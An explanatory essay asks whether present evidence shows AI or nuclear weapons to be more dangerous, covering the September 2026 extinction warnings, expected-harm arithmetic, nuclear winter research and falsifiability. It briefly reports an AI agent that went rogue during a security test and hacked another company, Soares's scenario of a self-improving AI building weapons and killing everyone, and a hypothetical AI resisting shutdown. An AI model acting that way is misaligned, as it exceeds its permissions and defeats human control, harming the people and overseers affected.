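# Can present evidence show whether AI or nuclear weapons are more dangerous?

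## What does it mean to call AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons release the energy of atomic nuclei as blast, heat and radiation. The United States dropped two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used one in war since. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or planning an experiment. Scientists, company heads and politicians have compared the dangers of the two for several years, mostly while arguing about how governments should treat AI. The comparison is awkward because nuclear weapons have a record of mass killing and AI has no comparable one, and because the people most worried about AI are often thinking of systems that nobody has built yet.

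A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, find a fault in a program or answer a question about virology. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, so it can act as well as answer questions. It receives a goal, takes a step such as running a program or sending a message, reads the result and picks the next step, often without a person approving each one. When a model only answers questions, a person has to carry out any harm that follows, but an agent may be able to cause harm without one.

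### The dispute of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Reuters text in NDTV's *'Self-regulation Is Not Enough'*.

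At the end of the month, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, raised a different worry. He told NBC that AI is "powerful enough to drive events that, you know, cause a billion deaths" (excerpted in Scribner, 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*). Two days after that broadcast, the New York Times published his conversation with Ezra Klein (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). Gates said there that AI's ability "to empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions" was something "that exists today". He called AI the most dangerous thing humans had ever gone near and said, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing."

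His reasons were fairly specific. As Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, relates, Gates held that AI had crossed one threshold in biology and another in cyberattack early in 2026. For the cyber threshold he cited models that find security flaws in code which people had been checking for more than 20 years. For the biological one he argued that designing a new pathogen used to take a nation state, and that small groups with the latest tools can now do it. (Whether tests of AI models bear him out on biology is a matter of its own.)

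Gates also qualified his warning in ways that the headlines tended to leave out. He told NBC that it would be "pretty hard to get to 100%", meaning the death of everyone. Financial Express' *Bill Gates warns of 'billion deaths'* reports that when asked whether AI was already out of control, he said no, because people can still switch the computers off. Free Press Journal's *'AI Powerful Enough To Enable A Billion Deaths'* notes that Gates claimed AI could enable a billion deaths but did not predict that they would happen.

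CNN had by then already put the extinction warnings to their critics. Its report, which Scripps News carried, came out before Gates gave these interviews, so the critics in it are answering people like Coxon and Hubinger, and not him. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that nobody can test the prediction. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said. (How far that demand is fair to claims about events without precedent is itself in dispute.)

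Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, wanted a "chain of physical evidence" before anyone legislates. He compared making a pathogen to building with Lego without the instructions, because the sequence, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and a single mistake ruins the result. He also said that chemical weapons are scarce even though blueprints for them are on the open internet, which he credits to laws and policing of the supply chain.

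Herbert Lin, a Stanford research scholar who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is the only one of these critics who ranks the two dangers. He acknowledged that AI amplifies some of the risk of nuclear war, but CNN paraphrased him as saying that the material risk still lies with the weapons themselves, not with an imagined future.

The same CNN report presents the opposing view of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. CNN writes that Soares considers the details of how this would happen unimportant, since an AI that could improve itself without human help would find methods that people cannot imagine. He worries about an AI that starts with almost no resources and ends up building its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, rather than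 one that seizes existing warheads. He argues that even an AI that didn't hate anyone would kill people as a by-product if more computers served its goals and it had no reason to keep the planet habitable.

This kind of inference can be reasonable. A beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without foreseeing a single move, but only because the beginner knows how strong the champion is. Soares's reply makes the argument depend on the premise that someone will build an overwhelmingly strong AI, rather than on a specific mechanism, and it gives people who doubt that premise no reason to accept it. Xing called this "handwaving", tolerable in conversation but not in legislation.

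Khlaaf's criticism mostly doesn't apply to Gates, because researchers can test what today's models enable a would-be poisoner to do. Xing's applies directly, because Gates talked about *designing* a pathogen and Xing's doubts are about nearly everything that comes after the design.

### Earlier versions of the comparison

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; some specialists in nuclear disarmament; and Bill Gates. The statement lists these risks together without ranking them, so a person could have signed it in good conscience while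 thinking nuclear war ten times as likely as an AI catastrophe, or the reverse.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, quote Elon Musk as saying that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, but they give no probability or time period for this claim. According to NDTV, the head of Musk's company xAI was among five chief executives who called for slower development of AI in September 2026. A person could support slower development however they ranked the two risks.

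Gates had used the comparison in 2023 to calm people down. Fortune (2023) reported that in a July blog post he likened the new language models to cars and nuclear weapons, two inventions that had frightened the public and that rules had made tolerable. He wrote that the nonproliferation regime had its faults but had prevented all-out nuclear war. In 2026 he used nuclear weapons to make the opposite point, and by his account AI had changed in the meantime. The two comparisons also address different questions, since the first was about whether governments can manage a danger and the second was about how big the danger is.

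### Four things "more dangerous" can mean

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons concerns mass harm, which means deaths in the thousands or more, or damage of comparable gravity, from one event or one linked chain of events. Danger in the ordinary sense is broader. It includes all the concerns about AI that Bill Gates listed in an interview for NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026): biosecurity and cybersecurity, the job market, people who depend on AI for their relationships, and control. It also includes job losses on the scale of the Depression, which Gates was telling the United States to prepare for by December, according to *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026).

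Even when narrowed this way, "more dangerous" can mean at least four things. It can mean *harm done so far*, measured in deaths and damage. It can also mean *harm possible today*, which is what people could cause, deliberately or by accident, with the weapons and AI systems that exist now. Risk analysts usually mean *expected harm*. They multiply the probability of each bad event over a stated period by its severity, such as the number of people it would kill, and add up the results. People who talk about extinction often mean the *worst conceivable outcome*, however unlikely.

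A hypothetical village illustrates the difference. It lies below an old dam and next to a new chemical depot. The dam burst once and killed 200 people. It now holds enough water to kill 1,000, and engineers give it a 1% chance of failing in the next decade. The depot has never hurt anyone. A leak from its present tanks could kill 50, but the owner plans to enlarge it until a leak could kill 5,000. The engineers also put the chance of a leak at full size in the same decade at 1%.

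The dam is more dangerous judged by harm done so far (200 deaths to none) and by harm possible today (1,000 deaths to 50). Over the decade, though, the depot has the higher expected toll (1% of 5,000 is 50, against 10 for the dam), and its worst outcome is five times as bad. Over the coming year, before any enlargement, the dam is again more dangerous, with about one expected death against half a death for the depot, even if the chance of a leak that year is a full 1%. Two villagers could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about which is more dangerous. The case against the depot also depends on a forecast that the owner will go through with the enlargement, much as many warnings about AI depend on the forecast that development will continue as it has.

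Nuclear weapons have done more harm than AI so far, and this is not in dispute. In 2024, Klyman and Piliero included in their list of what sets AI apart that it "has not yet caused mass deaths". Neither Gates nor Soares claimed in September 2026 that this had changed.

Gates and Lin do disagree about the harm possible today, and on this point Gates's phrase looks too strong. CNN's reporter describes nuclear weapons as generally understood to be capable of killing everyone. That is contestable, but if it is even roughly right, a billion deaths through AI would make AI comparable to nuclear weapons, not make nuclear weapons look like nothing.

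Gates's ranking probably depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, but he worries that small groups can get hold of AI. He adds that the American government was full of people who understood nuclear weapons and has to catch up on AI, and he told NBC that controlling AI is "more difficult" than Cold War arms control was. Klyman and Piliero similarly argue that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once a company has released it openly. These are all arguments that catastrophe is more probable with AI, so they belong under expected harm, though Gates attached no probability to them.

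Hubinger did, and the ranking depends heavily on his figure. CNN puts the world's population at 8.3 billion, so a 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years comes to 830 million expected deaths. A nuclear war that killed a billion people, a round number used only for illustration, would need an 83% chance of happening in the same ten years to match that. But if the chance of extinction by AI is one in a thousand, the expected toll falls to 8.3 million, and the same war would match it with a probability of only 0.83%. So people who accept Hubinger's estimate will rank AI far ahead, while those who think it is a hundred times too high may well rank nuclear weapons first.

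The sums also treat the two dangers as separate, but they aren't entirely. If AI made a nuclear war more likely, as Lin allows it might, the deaths could be attributed to both. Khlaaf thinks AI agents would have trouble getting at the controls, because nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Her example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, which someone had to carry inside on a USB drive. But someone evidently did, so the lack of a connection was not enough to keep the worm out.

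The worst conceivable outcome is the least useful of the four for comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Soares imagines AI killing every human. If a nuclear war could also cause extinction, the two are tied. People who expect some humans to survive even the largest nuclear war will rank AI as more dangerous, but that ranking doesn't account for how likely either outcome is.

### Can a weapon and a technology share a scale?

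Some people reject the comparison because a warhead is a weapon, while AI is a technology with thousands of uses. To them, it is a bit like asking whether a rifle is more dangerous than electricity. Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities, and their best example is that peaceful and military uses are harder to separate in AI. A nuclear power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors know what to look for. But the same AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) partly accepts the objection. He argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its small chance of irreversible catastrophe, and the Industrial Revolution in its general effect on work and production.

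The objection does not rule out comparison in general. Public health officials compare deaths from cars with deaths from guns, which makes sense because a death is the same unit in both cases. But the objection does have force against claims about harm possible today. When Gates told NBC that there had never been a weapon as powerful as "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools", he was comparing a weapon with a combination of tool and user. A fair comparison would count nuclear warheads together with governments willing to launch them. It would also subtract from the AI side what the same people could have done with textbooks and a search engine. Researchers call the remainder uplift, and only that part is due to AI.

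Measuring the harm done so far raises a milder version of the same problem, since someone must decide which deaths to attribute to AI when a person, a laboratory and a model all played a part. Expected harm is laborious to estimate, because there are many routes to disaster and each needs its own probability, but the sum still makes sense. The objection doesn't affect comparisons of the worst conceivable outcome, because extinction would be just as bad if a general-purpose technology caused it.

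### What can support a claim of danger

Much of the disagreement between Xing and Soares is about how to support a claim that something is dangerous, not about whether AI or nuclear weapons are more dangerous. Such claims can rest on several kinds of support, and most serious ones rest on more than one.

Observed harm is the most familiar kind of evidence. For nuclear weapons, the examples are Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Examples for AI include a July 2026 incident in which, by OpenAI's account, an agent went rogue during a security test and hacked into another company. That harm was real but far from mass harm. Measured capability is what tests show a technology can do before it has caused damage, such as a warhead's explosive yield on a test range or a model's success at finding flaws in old code. Another kind of evidence is an understood mechanism, in which every step from cause to harm is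 known and holds up. Physicists have this for a nuclear explosion, but Xing objects that nobody has shown it for a pathogen that a chatbot helped to design.

Modelled projection uses known quantities to estimate what would happen in conditions that no one has observed. Climate scientists do this when they calculate how soot from burning cities would cool the earth after a nuclear war. The *AI 2027* scenario, which Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped to write, does the same for AI with much less certain inputs. In expert judgement, a knowledgeable person weighs everything and gives an estimate, such as Hubinger's 10%, through reasoning that others cannot fully retrace.

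Observed harm is not always the strongest evidence of danger. On 1 August 1945, no atomic bomb had killed anyone in war. The evidence of the danger was a well-understood mechanism and a single test in the New Mexico desert. Anyone who dismissed the danger as speculation because there were no victims would have been badly wrong within the week, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Extensive observed harm can also be weak evidence of a larger harm. For example, if AI were used to hack a thousand companies, that would not establish that it can cause a plague.

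Most claims in this dispute fall somewhere on a range between "present evidence" and "speculation". Gates's statement about bioterrorism draws on measured capability, but it also depends on laboratory steps that Xing doubts. Soares's prediction is more speculative because it concerns systems that do not exist. Claims about nuclear weapons also vary. People have seen a bomb destroy a city, but the claim that a war fought with thousands of them would kill billions is an inference from two cities, a long series of tests and a set of climate models.

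## How much of what we know about nuclear danger has been observed?

Only some of what people know about nuclear weapons comes from observation: the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the tests and the number of warheads. The death tolls quoted for a large nuclear war are calculations. Any claim that such a war is likely or unlikely is a judgement, based on less evidence than the calculations.

### Deaths, tests and warheads

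The only evidence from war comes from the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American military investigators estimated soon after the war that the two bombs had killed about 110,000 people by the end of 1945, while a later re-examination led by Japanese scientists put the total at about 210,000. Hiroshima accounts for 70,000 of the lower figure and 140,000 of the higher. The total is uncertain because the fires burned the city records, which often omitted soldiers and Korean forced labourers anyway, and some families had no survivors to report a death. Even the best-documented number in the subject is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, and scaling it up to estimate deaths in a bigger war also scales up the uncertainty.

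Testing added direct measurements of blast, heat and radiation, at yields up to 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The physicians' campaign group IPPNW counts more than 2,000 detonations since the Trinity test of July 1945. Tests also exposed some bad calculations. In 1954 American designers expected about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo test in the Marshall Islands and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the fuel would not add to the yield. But governments tested in deserts, on atolls and underground, and no test set fire to a modern city.

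People can also count the weapons themselves, at least approximately. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and armed forces had deployed 4,012. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, give the same total but 3,912 deployed, with about 2,100 ready for use at short notice. The matching totals are only limited confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda worked on both counts and governments keep the exact numbers secret. An error of a few hundred would not matter for judging the harm possible today, because there would still be thousands of working warheads and crews ready to launch them.

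### From burning cities to famine

The direct deaths in a large nuclear war are the easier part to calculate. Modellers know roughly what an explosion of a given yield does at a given distance, and they can lay that over a map of where people live. The main unknown is what the attackers would aim at.

Predicting nuclear winter takes a longer chain of reasoning. Bombs set cities alight, and the separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a single blaze whose powerful column of rising air carries black soot upwards. If the soot gets into the stratosphere, above the weather, rain can't wash it out, and sunlight warms it, which lifts it further. It then spreads around the world and dims the sunlight for years, so harvests fail even in countries that had no part in the war.

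In 2022 a Rutgers-led team combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They modeled five wars between India and Pakistan and one larger war with attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several American allies.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons on urban targets | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food at the end of year two (millions) |
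|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

In every row, hunger kills far more people than the bombs do, and in the largest war it kills about 15 times as many. Even the smallest war cuts the calories from the main crops by 7% worldwide over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since UN records began in 1961. The largest war cuts them by around 90% and cools the world's croplands by up to 14.8°C.

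These results depend heavily on what people do with the remaining food. The famine column assumes that countries stop trading food and give people half of their livestock grain. Each country then feeds as many people as it can keep alive and gives the rest nothing. Under these assumptions, 2.5 billion people die of hunger after the war with 47 million tonnes of soot. The modellers also tested a case in which people eat all of the crops now fed to livestock, waste nothing at home and share food equally across the world. The same harvests could then, in principle, feed everybody. The modellers thought equal sharing unlikely, and pointed out that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 although the world grew plenty of food.

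The team also left out factors that would raise or lower the toll. Farmers might switch to hardier crops or grow food in greenhouses, but shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and stronger ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, would make farming harder.

### Does the soot rise high enough?

The Rutgers-led team based its famine models on amounts of soot reaching the stratosphere that it took from earlier work, rather than calculating them from the physics of fire. The fiercest dispute in the field is about those amounts.

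Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, simulated the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan each detonate 50 weapons of 15 kilotons (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). They modelled the fireball, the fire and the smoke. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the usual figure of 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain removes it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

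When they also placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate model gave much the same cooling as earlier studies had. So the two camps broadly agree about what soot at that height would do to the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a side-by-side comparison, traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

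Alan Robock, a Rutgers climate scientist and one of the 2022 team, had objected with colleagues that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, and stopped too early. They also said it ignored the heat released when water vapour condenses in a rising plume, which lifts smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, Reisner, Koo, Hunke and colleagues (2019) ran more simulations to answer the objection about fuel, and defended their wind speed and running time. They conceded that the effect of condensation needed more research. They also accepted that their fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because so much of the construction there is concrete.

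The predicted cooling depends largely on how much fuel burns. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist, Tang and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, simulated fires with different amounts of fuel. At 10 kilograms per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the average global climate did not respond. At 160 kilograms per square metre, with 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies.

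Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that institutional interests have shaped this debate. University and civilian scientists have generally found severe cooling, while it has generally been doubted by scientists at the weapons laboratories, whose employers benefit from a strategy in which nuclear weapons remain usable. That is a reason to read the laboratories' work closely, but it doesn't settle how much fuel a hectare of Karachi holds. The Livermore result also only partly fits the pattern, since Livermore is a weapons laboratory and found cooling when enough fuel burned.

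*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an outside review that the National Academies published in June at the request of Congress. The committee did no new modelling and left out fallout, which was beyond its remit. It followed the chain from detonation to famine and concluded that uncertainty builds up at every link, but is relatively greater for the fires and their smoke, and for how ecosystems and people would respond. The table above is weakest in roughly the same places. The committee warned that past urban fires may be poor guides to fires in modern cities, and that nobody understands well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings.

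The committee also thought that many earlier studies had modeled wars too large for today's arsenals. Its own large-war scenario uses 2,000 warheads, while the Rutgers-led team's largest uses 4,400, which is more than are now deployed worldwide but less than half the number in military stockpiles. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* describes the study's main message as a call to examine the range of possible outcomes, not just the extremes. As Ross notes, the committee mostly avoided saying which side had the stronger argument about soot.

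A UN panel may do so. The General Assembly set it up in December 2024, and its 21 scientists are to report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Unlike the American committee, the panel will also cover radiation. The UN last studied the subject broadly in 1988, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments and other interested groups in New York in April 2026.

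The Los Alamos result concerns 100 small weapons, so it shouldn't be applied to a war with thousands of larger ones. Estimating that hundreds of millions would die if the United States and Russia aimed at each other's cities requires little more than known weapon effects and a population map. For an estimate in the billions, we must also assume that the soot would rise and the food system would break down.

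### Near misses and the chance of war

The probability of nuclear war is even harder to estimate, because there is nothing to simulate. People who believe it is high often point to near misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, its captain thought war might have begun and wanted the torpedo made ready, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, dissuaded him. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five missiles approaching from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

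Such episodes show that a mistake can lead toward nuclear use, which nobody could have proved from a diagram of the command system. But we can't tell from them how close anyone came to using a weapon. If Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine, his superiors would still have had to believe it without confirmation from ground radar, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. We can interpret these episodes as evidence that the safeguards worked, or only that two officers happened to be sensible.

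The world's survival puts some limit on how close the near misses can have been. Suppose there were ten incidents, each with a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear use. The chance of getting through all ten would be 1.7%, so either most of them were less dangerous than that or the world was extremely lucky. With only two such incidents, the chance would be 44%, and survival would not be surprising. Nobody knows the true number of incidents, because any count depends on what governments have declassified and on what counts as an incident.

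In 2023 a National Academies committee reviewed the methods for analysing the risk of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Its central difficulty was that there are too few past cases to calculate probabilities from. Analysts rely instead on expert judgement and on assumptions about what leaders want and how they would act under pressure. Nobody can test those assumptions the way an engineer tests a valve, and leaders may change their behaviour in response to the analysis. The consequences are better understood than the probabilities, but Ross reports that the Defense Department's assessments have been limited to "prompt military effects", such as blast and local fallout.

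An analyst can of course break the problem into parts. As an illustration, suppose that a grave crisis between nuclear powers comes once in 25 years and that one such crisis in ten leads to nuclear use. The yearly risk is then 0.4%. If one crisis in three leads to nuclear use, it is about 1.3%. History offers some guidance on how often crises come, but almost none on what fraction of them would end in nuclear use. (Surveys of experts and forecasters produce numbers for nuclear war as well, and those numbers are judgements too.)

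### What a clean record is worth

Another approach ignores the causes and uses only the record. Counting 2026 as complete, there have been 81 calendar years since 1945 without a nuclear attack. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials has a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of happening on the next trial. The derivation starts by treating every yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then gives more weight to the values that fit the record better, and takes the average.

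For nuclear attack that gives (0 + 1)/(81 + 2), or 1/83, about 1.2% a year. We can also estimate how high the risk could have been without making the record very surprising. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of 81 years in a row without an attack is (1 − *p*)^81. That chance falls below 5% when *p* is higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6%.

Both numbers are for any nuclear attack, even one small bomb on an airfield, so they are not the probability of the wars in the table. They also depend on seemingly minor choices. Starting the count in 1945 instead of 1946 adds the one year with nuclear attacks and doubles the estimate, to 2/84 or 2.4%, though there is a fair case for leaving out 1945 because only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. Using a different standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, halves the original estimate to about 0.6%. The record therefore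 suggests a risk of about 1% a year, which could be roughly twice as high or half as high depending on the method alone.

The same calculations are nearly useless for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and in that time no AI system has caused a mass-casualty event. The rule gives 1/6, or about 17% a year, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), about 53%. Most of that 17% comes from the rule's starting assumption, because the rule gives 1/2 with no record at all and four years without such an event have only lowered it to 1/6. Any product with the same four-year record, such as a brand of kettle, would get the same figure, so it doesn't show that AI is 14 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The four years also give little reassurance, since they are compatible with a risk of one in two every year.

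All of these calculations assume that the yearly risk stays constant, but for nuclear weapons it hasn't. In 1946 one country had a handful of bombs. The world total peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026), and is now about a sixth of that, spread among nine governments. The number available for use has risen for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). An average over the whole period may misstate the risk both in October 1962 and in a calm month in the 1990s.

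The assumption is worse for AI. The chatbots of 2023 mostly answered questions, while many of the systems of 2026 are agents, so an uneventful 2023 is evidence about the models of 2023. If the risk is growing with capability, next year's risk could exceed even 53%. Better safeguards could reduce it, and we can't tell from the record which effect is stronger.

The record may also understate the danger, because only survivors can keep one. If a thousand planets like Earth each had a 5% yearly risk of a war that left nobody alive, about 16 would still have historians after 81 years, and their records would show no such war. With a 1% yearly risk, about 443 planets would have historians, and their records would show the same thing. How far to correct for this is disputed, because survival is about 28 times as likely at the lower risk, and some philosophers think survivors can treat their survival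 as evidence that their risk was low.

For most nuclear attacks the correction is probably small, because the loss of one city, or even a war that killed a hundred million people, would have left many people to record it. So the 81 years without a nuclear attack are decent evidence about attacks of that size, but much weaker evidence about a war that ends civilisation. Likewise, the absence of an AI-assisted poisoning with thousands of victims is some evidence about that risk, but the absence of an extinction is almost no evidence, since nobody would be here to record one.

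### The bomb before there was a record

Physicists set out the physical case for the atomic bomb more than five years before one killed anyone. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum warning the British government that such a bomb was feasible. Many physicists had assumed that it would need tonnes of uranium, too much for an aircraft to carry. Frisch and Peierls instead asked how much pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that splits most readily, it would need.

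They estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, at about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 52 kilograms, nearly 90 times as much. They had overestimated how readily uranium-235 nuclei split when neutrons hit them, which made their sphere about a quarter of the true width. Because mass grows with the cube of the width, this accounts for most of the error.

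Frisch and Peierls were right about nearly everything that mattered for policy. They calculated that a 5-kilogram bomb would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite, and saw that it would have to bring pieces of uranium together very fast. They expected radiation to kill people after the blast and doubted that anyone could use the weapon without killing large numbers of civilians. Since they knew of no shelter that would protect people, they thought the most effective reply to such a bomb would be the threat of a similar one.

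The memorandum was credible in 1940 because other people could check each step. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in 1938, and by 1939 physicists had measured the energy released and detected the spare neutrons that a chain reaction needs. That left a short calculation and a few uncertain numbers, which laboratories could measure. Expertise in physics would not have been enough by itself, since some of the scientists who later worked on the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and it did not.

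The conclusion also allowed for a large error. The practical question was whether a bomb would fit in an aircraft, and it would with a critical mass of either 600 grams or 52 kilograms. The estimate rose as measurements improved, and by 1941 the British committee that followed up the memorandum was using about 11 kilograms. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. The measurements could instead have ruled out such a bomb. If uranium-235 had interacted with neutrons one-tenth as readily, the critical mass would have been around 50 tonnes, too heavy for any aircraft of the time.

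## What standard of evidence should a claim about unprecedented harm meet?

In 1940 anyone who doubted Frisch and Peierls could measure how readily uranium-235 interacts with neutrons, and a bad enough result would have refuted them. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, thinks warnings of extinction by AI offer no such test. In an essay a16z published in June 2023, he called the position "non-scientific" and asked what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complained that the usual answer is that he can't prove extinction won't happen. Khlaaf and Xing make similar demands, Khlaaf for falsifiability and Xing for a chain of physical evidence.

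### Andreessen's argument, premise by premise

Andreessen made the case at more length on Lex Fridman's podcast. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the interview into premises, including some that he left unstated but that his argument needs. They do not judge whether the premises are sound. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Arguments that AI will destroy humanity have no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and nothing could falsify them.
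2. Claims like that are religious speculation, not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
4. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary (unstated).
5. The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that is able enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.
6. A self-contradictory argument cannot be sound science (unstated).
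7. Arguments that are both unfalsifiable and self-contradictory are unfounded speculation (unstated).

The conclusion is that the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence is unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern.

Much of this is right. If a warning fits every possible observation, no evidence can test it, and the most frightened person wins the argument by default. Requiring people to name a test in advance prevents that. It also helps if they must name a mechanism, because others can then check each step, as Xing does when he asks about particular stages of laboratory work. The burden of proof also has to fall on someone. Andreessen was answering people who, by his account, wanted restrictions that went as far as airstrikes on data centres, and anyone who asks for an airstrike should have to show more than that harm is possible.

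But premises 1 and 5 conflict, because showing that a claim contradicts itself refutes it, and a claim that can be refuted isn't unfalsifiable. (Andreessen may have had different versions of the claim in mind, which a reconstruction by language models could merge.) Premise 5 is also doubtful because great skill at reaching a goal doesn't guarantee that the goal is the one somebody intended. For example, a chess program that no human can beat will still try to beat a six-year-old whose parents wanted her to enjoy the game.

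Premise 2 concerns how to classify a claim. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as a way to tell science from non-science, but it doesn't measure how likely a claim is to be true.

Andreessen's questions also apply to his own reassurance. He writes that AI will not destroy the world, mainly because it is mathematics and code, isn't alive and so doesn't want anything. An AI system that resisted being switched off might seem to falsify this, but a defender could reply that it was only computing and didn't want anything. The claim about wanting is then compatible with any behaviour, so it can't be used to judge whether the system is safe.

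### Untestable, or untestable so far

People call a claim unfalsifiable in several different situations. Someone might hold that an AI system's misbehavior proves the danger, and that good behavior proves it too, because the system must be hiding its intentions. Andreessen's complaint of unfalsifiability is fair here, since no result could count against this view.

Other claims can be tested only by waiting. If Coxon had said that AI *will* kill everyone by the end of the decade, human survival into 2031 would prove him wrong. He said "could", which is harder to refute, and a probability is nearly as hard. If we read Hubinger's estimate as exactly 10% within ten years, it implies a 90% chance that humanity survives, while a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% implies a 99.9% chance. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.11, and extinction would leave nobody to compare the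 estimates.

Some claims are also dangerous to test. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect evidence about powerful AI usually requires someone to build it, which raises the risk if there is one. The paper therefore looks for theoretical ways forward. It reasons about hypothetical agents with unlimited powers of optimisation, without taking a position on whether such agents are realistic. This is reasonable theoretical work, but it can't show how close any real system is to being such an agent.

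Researchers can't test nuclear winter directly either, since that would mean burning a hundred cities and measuring the effect on harvests. But they can test parts of the chain separately, and sometimes a natural event provides the test. In 2017, forest fires in British Columbia put smoke into the lower stratosphere, and over about two months scientists tracked it as it rose from roughly 12 to 23 kilometres. This supports the models' assumption that soot at that height lifts itself further, but it doesn't show whether a burning city would send soot that high.

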